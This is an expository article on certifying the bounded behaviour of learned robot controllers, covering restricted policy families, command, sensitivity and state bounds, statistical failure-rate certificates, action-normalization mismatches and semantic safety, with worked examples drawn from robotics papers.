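# Certifying bounded behaviour of learned robot controllers through restricted policy families

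## Robot controllers, policy families and certificates

A robot controller is the rule that turns a robot's sensor readings into commands for its motors. Engineers write many controllers by hand and increasingly produce others by machine learning. A training procedure adjusts the numbers inside a neural network until the robot does its task well in simulation or its movements match recorded human demonstrations. Learned controllers now fly drones and fold laundry, but their designers can rarely work out from the numbers what the robot will do in a situation that training did not cover.

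A designer can make a robot's behaviour more predictable by restricting, before training begins, the set of controllers that training can produce. This set is called a policy family ("policy" is the machine-learning term for a controller). The designer then uses the restrictions to prove, or estimate from data, a bound on what the robot will do.

### The closed loop

A controller works in a cycle. The robot takes a measurement, the controller computes a command, and the motors carry it out, moving the robot. A small drone may repeat this cycle 100 times a second. Engineers call the controller and the robot running together a closed loop because each command affects the next measurement. In open-loop control, the robot carries out a list of commands without measuring the results.

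Majumdar, Farid and Sonar (2020), in *PAC-Bayes Control*, write the robot's motion as

x(t+1) = f(x(t), u(t); E)

Here t counts time steps, x(t) is the robot's state at step t, and u(t) is the command at that step. The state is a list of numbers that describes the robot, such as its position, tilt and speed. E is the environment, which means everything outside the robot that affects the run, such as obstacles in a room, gusts of wind or the object a gripper has to pick up. The function f stands for the physics, and it gives the next state from the present state, the present command and the environment.

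The controller usually has no direct access to the state. It works from sensor readings, which depend on both the state and the environment. For example, a depth camera gives a different image if the robot turns or if someone moves a chair. The controller is therefore a function from readings (or a history of readings) to commands. A rollout is one complete run of the controller in one environment for a fixed number of steps. Majumdar and colleagues give each rollout a cost between 0 and 1. For an obstacle course, a designer might count a collision as 1 and a run without one as 0. In their basic set-up, E also includes the starting state and every other source of chance, so a given controller's rollout depends only on the environment.

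### Controllers with parameters

So that training can adjust the controller, the designer writes it as a formula with adjustable numbers, called parameters. Each setting of the parameters gives one controller, and the controllers from all the settings make up the family. A family can also be a list of, say, fifty hand-written controllers.

The simplest useful formula is a linear rule, which multiplies each measurement by a fixed number, called a gain, and adds up the results. *Data-based Low-conservative Nonlinear Safe Control Learning* (2026) gives an example with four measurements: the angle and speed of a motor and the angle and speed of the link it drives. The learned controller consists entirely of four gains, −82.97, −3.34, −75.98 and −41.74. Because there is so little to analyse, the method can also certify an operating range. If the motor starts within 8.79° of its rest position and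 the link within 3.57°, with similar limits on their speeds, the system stays inside those limits and settles back to rest.

A neural network is a longer formula. It passes the measurements through layers of simple units, each of which takes a weighted sum of its inputs and applies a fixed nonlinear function to the result. The weights are the parameters. In *RAPTOR*, Eschmann, Albani and Loianno (2025) trained a small three-layer network, with 2,084 parameters, that flies ten different real quadrotors (drones with four rotors) weighing from 32 grams to 2.4 kilograms. It runs on the microcontroller of even the smallest one, but nobody could tell how it will behave by reading its parameters.

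Vision-language-action (VLA) models, at the far end, are large networks that map camera images and an instruction to robot actions. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes a model with about 5 billion parameters. Its inputs include several camera images, the positions of the robot's joints and an instruction such as "clean up the kitchen". A network of 4 billion parameters, pretrained on images and text, processes these inputs. A smaller network of 860 million parameters then produces an action chunk, which is a short sequence of future commands. VLA-controlled robots often execute only the first part of a chunk before computing a new one. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) points out that the commands within a chunk run open-loop. The policy therefore responds to new observations once per chunk, not at every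 step.

A large controller can come from a much smaller policy family. In *ScaleVLA*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) built a VLA model around a frozen vision-language network of 552 billion parameters and trained only the much smaller part that generates actions. Training therefore chose among action generators attached to one fixed network. A proof about the finished controller would still have to account for the frozen network, because the robot's commands depend on it.

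### Why a good average does not bound behaviour

Training usually reduces an average, such as the cost over the training environments or the mismatch between the controller's commands and those of a human demonstrator. A controller with a low average can still produce very bad rollouts, partly because its errors affect its later inputs. A slightly wrong command puts the robot in a slightly wrong place, where the next reading is a little unfamiliar and the next command may be worse. If a controller runs 50 times a second and the loop magnifies any deviation by 5% at each step, a deviation of one millimetre grows to about 13 centimetres in two seconds. If the loop instead shrank deviations by 5% at each step, the same deviation would fall to about 0.006 millimetres.

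Researchers who train robots from demonstrations call this growth compounding error. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) proved that it can occur even when the robot is stable both on its own and under the expert's control. There are imitation problems of this kind in which the learned controller's error in execution exceeds its error on the demonstrations by a factor that grows exponentially with the length of the run. The argument uses two possible robots, each with its own expert. Each expert's rule stabilizes its own robot but would destabilize the other, and there are too few demonstrations to tell which robot is the real one. Sending no commands would be safe in both cases but would not imitate either expert. In a simulation of such a system, sending no commands gave larger errors at first but did better in the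 end than every learned controller.

The theorem is a worst-case result for controllers that respond smoothly and without randomness, or with noise that does not depend on the state. Simchowitz and colleagues found that action chunks reduce the problem in their example, and they proved that sufficiently varied demonstrations avoid it. Still, a low training error does not bound what the robot does once its own commands determine what it senses.

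New environments are the other difficulty. Majumdar and colleagues ask how likely a drone is to succeed in an unfamiliar place after it has flown through a thousand obstacle courses. Its record on those courses does not settle the question, and success rates can drop sharply in new surroundings. On one set of simulated tabletop tasks, Yu and colleagues found that their 552-billion-parameter model's success rate fell from 98.6% to 31.2% when the surroundings were changed without retraining. On another set it fell from 96.8% to 47.8%. The smaller models they compared did worse on average under such changes, so scale helps, but the 552-billion-parameter model still failed in more than half of the changed cases. On a real two-armed robot, the model plugged in a phone charger in 9 of 10 trials near the positions it had trained on, and in 8 of 15 after the experimenters moved the charger or the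 power strip. Those trial counts are small, but the drop is consistent with the simulated results.

### Certificates

A certificate is a stated bound on behaviour, together with the proof or data that supports it and the assumptions it needs. The bound may concern, for example, a region of space, a failure rate or the response to a disturbance. "The drone will not crash" is only a claim. "The drone will leave its permitted range of positions, tilts and speeds in at most 1% of flights" comes closer, but a reader also needs to know the starting states, the wind, the length of the flights, and whether they are simulated or real.

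Producing the evidence needed to certify learning robots is hard. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026), the report of a workshop of verification researchers and roboticists, lists unpredictable physical surroundings and black-box components among the main obstacles. Researchers have tried three ways around these obstacles.

The designer can guarantee the property by construction, which means building it into the whole family so that every parameter setting has it. In *React to Surprises*, Barbara, Wang and colleagues (2025) design families in which every controller keeps the closed loop stable. Stability therefore doesn't depend on the training method, the reward or the data, and it holds even if training stops halfway. The designer has to start with a model of the robot and usually a controller that already stabilizes it. The family may also leave out some controllers that would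 have performed better.

Another approach is to prove a property of the one controller that training produced, without considering the rest of the family. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) gives such proofs a common aim, which is to show that every run from a given set of starting states satisfies a written specification. For instance, to show that a robot never enters a forbidden zone, an analyst can compute a region that contains every state the closed loop can reach and check that it does not touch the zone. Most of these methods need an accurate model of the robot, and researchers have largely demonstrated them on small simulated systems. Many of the tools accept only networks of modest depth with simple units, so a designer who wants such a proof has a reason to restrict the family to networks the tools can handle,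 even though the proof itself covers only one controller.

A third approach is statistical and suits cases where nobody can write down a usable model of the environment. The designer runs the controller in many example environments and infers a bound on its average loss or failure rate in new ones. This bound can be too optimistic if the controller was chosen for its performance in those same examples. If 1,000 controllers each fail in half of all environments and all are tried in ten, on average about one will get through all ten by luck, and a training procedure that looks for the best record will pick it. One remedy is to test the chosen controller in environments that played no part in training or choosing it. The other is to widen the bound to allow for the choice, which is possible only if the range of choice is known. Majumdar and colleagues do the latter with a body of learning theory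 called PAC-Bayes. From 1,000 simulated training environments, they obtained a guarantee that a ground robot would cross new ones without collision at least 87.9% of the time on average. The guarantee does not cover any particular environment, holds with high probability over the draw of the training environments, and assumes that the new environments come from the same source.

### The order of the steps

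The designer fixes the policy family, trains a controller within it, certifies the result and then deploys it. The order matters because a guarantee by construction exists only once the formula is settled, and a bound that allows for the choice of controller has to account for every controller that training could have picked. If the designer dislikes the result and adds controllers to the family, the original bound no longer covers the choice.

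Cao, Curcio and colleagues (2026), in *Micro Neural Policies for Safe Real-Time Robotic Control*, applied the full procedure to a cart that balances a pole and to a quadrotor. Their families consisted of networks with two hidden layers of 2 to 32 units each, small enough for a cheap microcontroller. The network either computed the whole command or added a correction to a fixed linear rule. After training, they tested the controller in randomly drawn simulated scenarios, each consisting of a starting state and a sequence of disturbances. The controller failed a scenario if it broke a limit on the state or fell below a stated level of performance. They added any failing scenario to the training set and resumed training. For a controller that passed, they certified with 99% confidence that it fails in at most 1% of scenarios. This bound comes from testing the finished controller, so it does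 not depend on the family being small.

For the quadrotor, the version with the linear rule looked better in simulation. It was certified at all five network sizes, while the network alone was certified at three sizes at 50 commands a second and four at 100. Cao and colleagues then flew the best certified controller of each type on a real drone, which the certificates did not cover because they applied only to simulated scenarios. The plain network completed its course of waypoints, but the one with the linear rule crashed at both command rates. They blame the linear rule, which engineers had derived from an approximate model that did not match the real drone closely enough. The same combination had flown better than the plain network in a more detailed simulation that used the manufacturer's own model.

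Changing the controller between certification and deployment also undermines the guarantee. Engineers often compress a trained network to fit small hardware, and Cao and colleagues note that compression after verification invalidates the guarantee because the compressed network is a different controller.

### Where the idea comes from

Barbara and colleagues describe control design as defining a family of candidate controllers, then searching its parameters for a good one. Control engineers have worked on the first step for decades. For linear systems, they can use the Youla parameterization, a formula that covers every stabilizing controller and no others, so any controller the search finds will be stabilizing.

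Researchers in deep reinforcement learning, which trains neural networks by trial and error, concentrated on how to search for a policy. The standard problem statement assumes no knowledge of the robot's physics, so they used general-purpose networks as their policy families and chose the architecture by experience. Those networks can represent almost any behaviour, which makes them powerful but also makes it hard to certify that the closed loop is stable or safe. Some roboticists compromised with residual learning, in which a network corrects a trusted controller, as in Cao and colleagues' second design. This makes training easier but does not usually enforce stability. Barbara and colleagues' families apply the older approach to neural networks. Ordinary gradient-based training can search these families, and every controller it can reach has the stability guarantee.

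## What it can mean for a robot's behaviour to be bounded

A designer may want to guarantee other properties besides stability. For a delivery robot in a hospital, the designer might want to limit the motor torques, how abruptly the robot reacts to a flickering sensor, how close it comes to patients, how far a push can move it, or how often it drops what it carries. The controller alone is enough to establish some of these limits, while others also require a model of the robot or trial runs in sampled environments.

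| What the bound limits | Example | What the analyst must know |
|---|---|---|
| Each command | Motor torque stays below 20 N·m | The controller |
| Sensitivity of commands to readings | A 1 cm change in a distance reading changes the commanded speed by at most 2 cm/s | The controller |
| States the robot reaches | The moving robot stays at least 0.5 m from people | The controller, a model of the robot, and limits on its surroundings, such as how fast people walk |
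| Response to disturbances | A 40 N push moves the hand by at most 10 cm | The controller, a model of the robot, and the kinds of disturbance to expect |
| Probability of failure | The robot drops its load in at most 1% of deliveries | How the controller performs in sampled environments, and what counts as a failure |

### Limits on each command

A command bound is the easiest bound to obtain. The designer adds a last step, called clipping, that replaces any value beyond a limit with the limit itself. *APECS* (2025), a control design built around a neural network, clips values to between −1 and 1 with the function s(x) = max(−1, min(1, x)). Clipping at −20 and 20 N·m would bound the torque commands of a drone network with 2,084 parameters, a VLA model with 5 billion, or a network with random weights. A designer who wants only a command bound therefore has no reason to restrict the policy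 family.

The clip has to act on the quantity that matters, which is often not what the network produces. He and Nakamura (2026), in *Task-Specified Compliance Bounds for Humanoids via Lipschitz-Constrained Policies*, use a network that outputs target joint angles for a humanoid robot 50 times a second. A fixed rule turns each target into a torque:

τ = Kp(q_target − q) − Kd·q̇

q is the joint's current angle, q̇ is its speed, and Kp and Kd are fixed gains. Suppose Kp is 100 N·m per radian and the joint is at rest. A target 0.1 radians away gives a torque of 10 N·m. If someone holds the limb back until the gap is 0.5 radians, the same target gives 50 N·m. Clipping the torque would prevent this increase, but clipping the target would not, because the target hasn't changed.

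Clipping also changes the controller, so a proof about the unclipped version may fail wherever the clip takes effect. *Braking within Barriers* (Gacsi, Kiss and Molnar, 2025) addresses this problem in a brake controller for cars whose left and right wheels have different grip. Part of the solution is to construct a region small enough that a backup controller never reaches its limits there. Clipping the backup controller's commands outside that region then leaves the proof valid.

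### Limits on sensitivity

A Lipschitz bound limits how much the command can change for a given change in the readings. A controller π has Lipschitz constant L if, for any two readings o₁ and o₂,

‖π(o₁) − π(o₂)‖ ≤ L·‖o₁ − o₂‖

The bars measure the size of a change. A small L prevents sensor noise from causing large changes in the commands. Clipping does not prevent them, because a clipped controller can still jump from one limit to the other when a reading barely changes.

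An analyst can compute an upper bound on L from the network's weights, without a model of the robot. *Learning Neural Observer-Predictor Models for Limb-level Sampling-based Locomotion Planning* (2025) gives the standard method for networks of ReLU units, which pass on positive numbers and replace negative ones with zero. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, whose spectral norm is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. The product of these norms is an upper bound on L, so three layers with norms of 3, 4 and 5 give a bound of 60. The true L may be much smaller, as *Learning Legged MPC with Smooth Neural Surrogates* (2026) points out, because the layers may not all stretch the same input the most.

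A restricted family does help here. *Spectral Normalization for Lipschitz-Constrained Policies on Learning Humanoid Locomotion* (2025) divides each weight matrix by its spectral norm, which limits the network's sensitivity to changes in its input, whatever weights result from training. This can worsen performance. *Enhancing Control Policy Smoothness by Aligning Actions with Predictions from Preceding States* (2026) notes that no single Lipschitz constant suits every part of the input space. For example, a robot may need to respond gently on an open floor and sharply near a staircase.

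He and Nakamura connect sensitivity to something an engineer can measure, the stiffness with which a joint resists being moved. For a single joint, their formula for the effective stiffness is

K_eq = Kp(1 − αJ)

J is the rate at which the network's output changes with the measured joint angle, and α is a scale factor, set to 0.25 in He and Nakamura's experiments. If J is positive, the target moves along with the displaced joint and the joint feels softer, while a negative J makes it feel stiffer. An ordinary Lipschitz limit of 2 on the size of J would allow any stiffness from 0.5 Kp to 1.5 Kp. Tightening that limit towards zero brings the stiffness closer to Kp, so it cannot force the stiffness below Kp. They also found that 2 was close to the lowest workable limit for their humanoid, and that lower values made the robot unstable.

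Smooth commands can still be dangerous. A controller that always commands full speed ahead has a Lipschitz constant of zero, but it will drive into any wall in its path.

### Limits on the states the robot reaches

Suppose a robot travels at 2 m/s and can brake at no more than 1 m/s². Its stopping distance is

v²/2b = 2²/(2 × 1) = 2 m

where v is the speed and b the braking rate. If an obstacle appears 1.5 m ahead, the robot hits it at 1 m/s even if it brakes as hard as it can from the first instant. Every command was within its limits, and so was the speed.

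To avoid the collision, the robot had to be moving more slowly before the obstacle came so close. At 1.5 m, it can stop in time only from speeds up to √(2 × 1 × 1.5), or about 1.7 m/s. The requirement therefore applies to distance and speed together. Gacsi and colleagues call the set of permitted states the constraint set, and warn that a vehicle with limited brakes may be unable to stay inside it. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026), a dissertation on mobile robots, uses "safe set" only for permitted states from which some allowed sequence of commands keeps the robot inside the set forever. To certify a particular controller, an analyst must also show that it chooses such commands.

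A tighter command limit can make a state bound harder to meet. With brakes twice as strong, the robot in the example would stop in 1 m, before reaching the obstacle. *Enforcing Mixed State-Input Constraints with Multiple Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2026) describes the general problem that the command needed for safety may lie outside the allowed range.

Roboticists have long built the stopping rule into controllers. Fox, Burgard and Thrun (1996), in *Controlling Synchro-drive Robots with the Dynamic Window Approach to Collision Avoidance*, had their robot RHINO consider only speeds and turns from which it could still stop safely. It drove at up to 95 cm/s among people. Mitsch, Ghorbal and Platzer (2013), in *On Provably Safe Obstacle Avoidance for Autonomous Robotic Ground Vehicles*, later used a computer theorem prover to verify a model of this method. In the model, the robot may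 choose a new path only if its distance d from the nearest obstacle satisfies

d > v²/2b + (A/b + 1)(Aε²/2 + εv) + V(ε + (v + Aε)/b)

If no path passes this test, the robot brakes along its previous path. A is the robot's greatest acceleration, ε the longest time before it can react, and V the greatest speed of any obstacle. The first term is the stopping distance from the example. The second is the distance the robot may travel before it reacts, plus the extra braking this requires. The third is how far an obstacle may approach in the meantime.

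These additions can be larger than the stopping distance itself. If the robot in the example can also accelerate at 1 m/s² and may take 0.1 seconds to react, it needs 2.41 m. That rises to 4.61 m if people may walk towards it at 1 m/s, and to 8.9 m if slippery ground may also halve its braking. Mitsch and colleagues proved versions of the rule for weakened brakes and for errors in the robot's measured position. The proofs do not depend on how the robot chooses among the paths that pass the test, so they cover any controller that applies the test, whether learned or hand-written.

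The proof also establishes only passive safety, which means that the robot does not hit anything while it is moving. A person may still walk into it after it has stopped, perhaps because it stopped in a bad place. Mitsch and colleagues therefore proved a second version, in which the robot leaves moving obstacles enough room to react and brake. In a longer treatment, *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots*, Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016) stress that such a proof covers every run of the model but cannot show that the model is realistic.

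To check a limit on contact force, the analyst similarly needs a model of the contact as well as the controller, because the force depends on the robot's speed and stiffness and on what it touches.

### Limits on the response to disturbances

A state bound is usually proved only for disturbances up to an assumed maximum size. A response bound limits the size of the effect according to the size of the cause, for instance to 2.5 mm of hand movement for each newton of push. One way to prove such a bound is to show that the closed loop is contracting, which means that runs from different starting states converge.

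The analyst must decide what the disturbance can do. The dissertation on mobile robots treats it as an opponent that can react instantly to the robot's command but cannot foresee later ones. A guarantee against this opponent also holds against ordinary wind of the same strength, which does not react to the robot. The guarantee is conservative, since real wind rarely pushes in the worst direction at every moment.

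He and Nakamura's experiments illustrate that training a controller to stay within a limit does not guarantee that it will. They added a penalty to the training objective whenever the calculated stiffness exceeded a chosen limit. In simulated stepping, the calculated stiffness stayed within the limit in the directions they sampled. They also put a steady 40 N load on the left hand of a simulated standing humanoid and estimated the hand's stiffness from its displacement. With the limit set at 1,000 N/m, the estimate was about 1,000 N/m. With a limit of 200 N/m, it was about 400 N/m, twice the limit. The penalty made the hand softer without enforcing the limit, and the stiffness formula leaves out how the network responds to joint speeds. On the real robot, a 2.5 kg weight dropped on a rope tied to the hand made it oscillate for 1.2 seconds under the soft controller and 2.4 seconds under an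 ordinary one. That is a useful improvement, but measuring the response to one disturbance does not bound the response to others.

### Limits on the probability of failure

A statistical certificate has two numbers, a limit ε on the failure probability and a probability δ that the procedure produces a false bound. Both are 1% in Cao and colleagues' certificates.

Even a small ε allows frequent failures if the robot is busy. If each delivery independently fails with probability 1%, the chance of at least one failure in 100 deliveries is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. The certificate also doesn't limit how bad a failure can be, unless the designer counts only failures above a certain severity.

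A proof can also support a probabilistic guarantee. Mitsch and colleagues note that an engineer can choose the obstacle speed V so that, say, 95% of obstacles are slower. The proof still holds for those obstacles, and the overall guarantee becomes a probability of safety.

### The same outputs, different motions

Each of these bounds applies to a particular quantity, and many learned controllers use networks that do not output physical commands directly. VLA models are trained on data from different robots and tasks, whose movements differ in size, so engineers normalize the commands, or rescale them to a standard range. *Transferring Vision-Language-Action Models to Industry Applications* (2025) describes a decoding step that converts the outputs back to physical units when the robot runs. A setting called a key selects the numbers for this conversion, which are usually stored in a separate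 file from the network's weights.

Tai (2026), in *Same Weights, Different Robot*, studied what happens if someone loads the wrong key. In the scheme Tai analyses, each dimension of movement has a low and a high value, taken from the 1st and 99th percentiles of a dataset. For a normalized output z,

command = low + z(high − low)

If a wrong key has the values low′ and high′, the command changes by

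(low′ − low) + z[(high′ − low′) − (high − low)]

For example, if the low and high values are −1 cm and 3 cm, an output of 0.4 means a movement of 0.6 cm forward. If they are −2 cm and 2 cm, the same output means 0.4 cm backward. *Direction-Scale Decomposition in Action Representation* (Duan, Yin and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from real datasets, in which a movement encoded with the statistics of one widely used dataset changes direction when decoded with those of another.

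Tai measures the change over a set of sample commands in two ways. The mean displacement is the length of the change in the six dimensions of arm movement, excluding the gripper, averaged over the samples. The tail measure is the share of samples in which that length is at least 0.20. Both use normalized units, not metres, and Tai presents 0.20 as a convenient scale for reporting, not a safety limit. Neither measure requires running the network or the robot.

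To see whether the changes matter, Tai replayed recorded demonstrations in LIBERO, a set of simulated manipulation tasks. Tai took 30 demonstrations from each of four groups of tasks and kept those that succeeded when decoded with the right key. Tai then replayed the same normalized commands from the same starting states, decoding them with a key from a related dataset. The table gives the number of successes.

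| Task group | Right key | Goal key | Spatial key | Long key | Mixed key |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 28 of 28 | – | 8 | 2 | 5 |
| Spatial | 26 of 26 | 4 | – | 0 | 3 |
| Object | 28 of 28 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Long | 23 of 23 | 0 | 0 | – | 1 |

For the Goal tasks under the Long key, the mean displacement was 0.199, and 43.5% of samples reached 0.20. Moving the conversion numbers a quarter of the way towards the wrong key cut successes from 28 to 17, and moving them halfway cut them to 7. Larger displacements generally went with more failures, but replays could fail often even when few samples reached 0.20. Under the Mixed key, only 0.3% of the Goal samples did, and 23 of the 28 replays failed. The gripper commands were the same under every key, so they do not explain the failures.

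A replay runs open-loop, so the simulated arm received no feedback when it went off course. A VLA model with camera input might correct some of the errors or make them worse, and Tai does not claim to predict failure rates on real robots. Mismatches occur in practice but are not always harmful. *When to Ask for Help* (2026) reports that, by default, the public code for the FiS-VLA model normalizes commands one way and decodes them another. Correcting this changed neither the model's prediction error nor its task results.

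A bound has to be in physical units and apply at the actuator. If a designer clips the network's output before decoding, the largest possible movement depends on which key someone loads. Doubling the key's range between low and high doubles both that movement and the Lipschitz constant. A clip on the decoded torque or speed holds under any key, although the arm may still move the wrong way. The command rate matters too, because a command to move 1 cm means 10 cm/s at ten commands a second and 50 cm/s at fifty. Tai recommends that developers record the key, the conversion numbers and the command rate with the network's weights, and treat a change in any of them as a change of controller.

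Bounds that rely on a model of the robot can also be wrong if the model receives actions in the wrong units. *Was the Model Given the Right Action?* (2026) describes a test of a learned model that predicts what a moving robot's camera will see. When the experimenters entered turns in degrees instead of radians, the prediction error rose from 0.085 to about 0.78, and the predicted scenes they inspected had degraded into texture.

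### Harm without excessive motion

A robot can hand a patient the wrong medicine slowly, smoothly and at a safe distance. Handing over the right bottle might require exactly the same movement, so no limit on motion can distinguish the two. *IS-Bench* (2025), a test of household robots, includes a rule that likewise depends on what the objects are rather than on force or speed: food and medicine must be stored apart so that nobody swallows the medicine by accident.

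Roboticists call this semantic safety. *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* (2026) places it on a spectrum with physical safety, since both kinds of mistake have physical consequences. Towards the semantic end, whether an action is safe depends more on context than on geometry, and the harm may come long after the movement. Mathematical methods that work for collisions are often inadequate there, because nobody has a formula for the set of harmful situations. Google DeepMind's robot models, described in *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025), accordingly combine high-level reasoning about whether an action is safe with separate low-level systems for hazards such as collisions.

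*HazardArena* (2026) shows how easily physical skill carries over to harmful tasks. The experimenters trained π0, a vision-language-action model, on harmless tasks, then gave a real robot both harmless instructions and matching dangerous ones. In one group of tasks, where both kinds of instruction called for the same hand-over movement, the robot completed 46.0% of the harmless tasks and 39.6% of the dangerous ones. After further training with examples of refusal, it completed 47.4% of the harmless tasks and 0.4% of the dangerous ones. A limit on speed or force would not have produced that change, because the safe and dangerous hand-overs used the same movement.

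A bound on the probability of failure can cover such harms if the tests include them and someone can recognize them. *Look Before You Jump In* (2026) provides 91 simulated household scenes in which carrying out an instruction would cause harm, such as a fire, an electric shock or a chemical hazard. Each scene comes with three instructions that hide the danger or give it an everyday reason, and a judge decides from the state of the simulation whether harm occurred. Judging only the outcome can still make a robot look safer than it is. *HazardArena* notes that a robot may start a dangerous procedure but lose its grip before finishing, which lowers the measured rate of harm even though the robot never refused.

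## Why fixing the family in advance could help, and the case for testing the final controller instead

Training may try thousands of controllers before it settles on one, and the designer cannot predict which one that will be. If a single bound covers every candidate, the designer doesn't need to predict it. The argument for fixing the family in advance has five premises:

1. The designer writes the family down before seeing the data that will support the certificate.
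2. Every controller that the robot might run belongs to the family.
3. The designer can prove the bound for every member, or estimate it for all members at once.
4. The bounded quantity, as the model defines it, is the one that matters physically.
5. The robot in use matches the model, or meets environments like the sampled ones.

If all five hold, the bound applies to the real robot whichever controller training produces. An estimated bound has a probability of at most δ of being wrong. The robot may still fail to do its job, since a controller that never switches the motors on meets any speed limit.

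Premise 4 fails if the bound limits a network's normalized output and someone loads the wrong conversion key. Premise 5 can fail even if the controller is unchanged, for instance when a floor gets wet. The first two premises are easy to break, though they look like bookkeeping.

### Hard cases for the first two premises

Suppose a designer runs each of 50 controllers 100 times, finds one that never failed, and then declares that the family contained only that one. If the designer had picked that controller before testing, 100 runs without a failure would support the claim, at 99% confidence, that it fails at most 4.5% of the time. But if all 50 controllers fail 5% of the time and their results are independent, there is a 26% chance that at least one completes its 100 runs without failing, and the designer would then make that claim falsely. At 99% confidence, the chance of a false claim should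 be at most 1%. The bound has to allow for all 50 controllers unless it is based only on new runs of the chosen one.

Narrowing the family does not invalidate a proof. If all 50 controllers respect a torque limit, so does any subset of them, however the designer chose it. Premise 1 therefore matters mainly for estimated bounds.

Engineers often fine-tune a controller on new data after approval. If the guarantee covers every parameter setting, and fine-tuning changes only the parameters, the new controller still belongs to the family and needs no new proof. It may leave the family if the engineers also add a layer, remove a clipping step or change the numbers that convert outputs to physical units. A proof or test that covered only the approved controller no longer applies after any of these changes, even if only the parameters change.

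A controller that keeps learning while the robot works is harder to certify, because switching between controllers can make the robot unstable even if each controller is stable on its own. Suppose the robot's state consists of two numbers, (a, b). Controller P makes the next state (2b, 0), and controller Q makes it (0, 2a). Either one, used alone, brings the state to (0, 0) within two steps. But if learning alternates between them, starting with Q, the state (1, 0) becomes (0, 2), then (4, 0), then (0, 8), and keeps growing. The designer therefore has to treat the learning rule as part of the controller and prove stability for parameters that change during a run. Clipping still limits each command during learning, because it applies at every step whatever the parameters are.

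A family can also be so wide that it excludes nothing. Premise 2 is then trivially true, but premise 3 fails for most useful bounds. A large general-purpose network can approximate almost any rule, including one that drives into walls, so nobody can prove that all its parameter settings avoid walls. Estimated bounds have a similar problem. *How good is PAC-Bayes at explaining generalisation?* (Picard-Weibel, Clerico and colleagues, 2025) notes that classical bounds, which allow for how badly an entire class of predictors could overfit, are often too loose to be meaningful for modern neural networks. Whether a family is too wide still depends on the bound, because clipping the torque gives even a large general-purpose network a torque limit.

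### Penalties and monitors

Many designers try to make learned controllers safe by subtracting a penalty from the reward when the robot breaks a rule. This changes which controllers score highest but does not remove any from the family. If a delivery robot earns 10 points for a delivery and loses 5 for passing too close to a person, training will favour a controller that passes too close whenever it cannot deliver otherwise. A larger penalty makes this less attractive, but the dangerous controllers remain in the family, and training may stop before finding a better one. He and Nakamura's stiffness penalty, for example, made the humanoid's hand softer but did not keep it within the limit.

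*CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) describes two refinements. PPO-Lagrangian adjusts the penalty during training according to how often the controller breaks the constraint. CPO projects each update onto a set of controllers that should satisfy the constraint. Both methods are meant to train safer controllers, not to certify them, and GS and colleagues warn that the resulting controllers often do not stay safe under the randomness of real use.

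A run-time monitor is a separate program that checks the robot's behaviour while it works. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) develops monitors that look for signs of approaching failure. One checks whether a controller's successive action chunks are consistent with each other, and another uses a vision-language model to judge whether the task is progressing. Neither needs to be trained on examples of failure. A monitor does not change the policy family, and if it only raises an alarm, which may come too late, it does not bound the robot's behaviour.

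The distinction is less clear when the monitor can override commands. The robot then runs the controller and the monitor together, so premise 2 applies to the combination. With Mitsch and colleagues' distance test, for example, the restricted family consists of every controller followed by the test, and their proof covers the whole family.

### Testing the finished controller

A sceptic may reply that fixing the family in advance is unnecessary. The designer could train a controller of any size, freeze it, and then run it in environments not used to train or choose it. If it runs in enough of them without failing, its failure rate is probably low.

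To make this exact, let p be the controller's true failure rate and N the number of independent rollouts. The chance that a rollout succeeds is 1 − p, so the chance that all N succeed is (1 − p)ᴺ. Now choose ε so that

(1 − ε)ᴺ = δ, which gives ε = 1 − δ^(1/N)

If p were greater than ε, the chance of N clean rollouts would be less than δ. A designer who announces "the failure rate is at most ε" only after N clean rollouts will therefore make a false announcement with probability at most δ. Since 1 − ε is never greater than e^(−ε), it also follows that

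ε ≤ ln(1/δ)/N

For 1,000 clean rollouts at 99% confidence, this is ln(100)/1,000, or about 0.46%. The table gives the exact bound for other numbers of rollouts and the robot time needed at five minutes per rollout.

| Clean rollouts | Failure rate at most (99% confidence) | Robot time |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20.6% | 1.7 hours |
| 50 | 8.8% | 4.2 hours |
| 100 | 4.5% | 8.3 hours |
| 1,000 | 0.46% | 83 hours |
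| 10,000 | 0.046% | 35 days |

The designer can still bound the failure probability when some rollouts fail. If k rollouts fail, the Clopper–Pearson bound is the largest p at which the chance of k or fewer failures is still at least δ. One failure in 1,000 rollouts raises the bound from 0.46% to about 0.66%, and five raise it to about 1.3%.

The derivation uses neither the number of parameters nor the policy family. *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification* (Langford, 2005) describes the same bound for classifiers as a game in which a learner has to convince a verifier. The only rule is that the learner must choose a classifier before seeing any test data. Applied to robots, this rule is premise 1 with a family of one controller.

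Langford adds that the bound depends on the unverifiable assumption that the examples are independent draws from the same source as future cases. N is therefore the number of independent environments, which may be smaller than the number of rollouts. The survey *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) points out that a claim about unseen objects depends on how many objects the experimenters tried. For example, a thousand grasps of the same ten mugs provide little evidence about how well the controller would grasp an eleventh.

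A test also certifies a controller only against the failures it is designed to detect. *MANIGUARD* (2026) found that 6–21% of each fine-tuned robot-arm controller's successful rollouts broke a safety specification on the way to the goal, so counting only task failures would have missed these violations. Counting only safety violations would also have been misleading, because among controllers used without fine-tuning on the tasks, half to four-fifths of the apparent safety came from rollouts in which the robot never engaged with a relevant object.

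GS and colleagues use fresh tests for controllers that a buyer cannot inspect. The vendor supplies only a program that takes in observations and returns actions, so the buyer could not check a proof about the vendor's policy family. A rollout fails if the robot misses its goal or exceeds its safety budget. With their example settings of a 5% failure limit and 90% confidence, 45 rollouts without a failure are enough. They repeat the test with different amounts of sensor and actuator noise to map the conditions in which the controller is acceptable.

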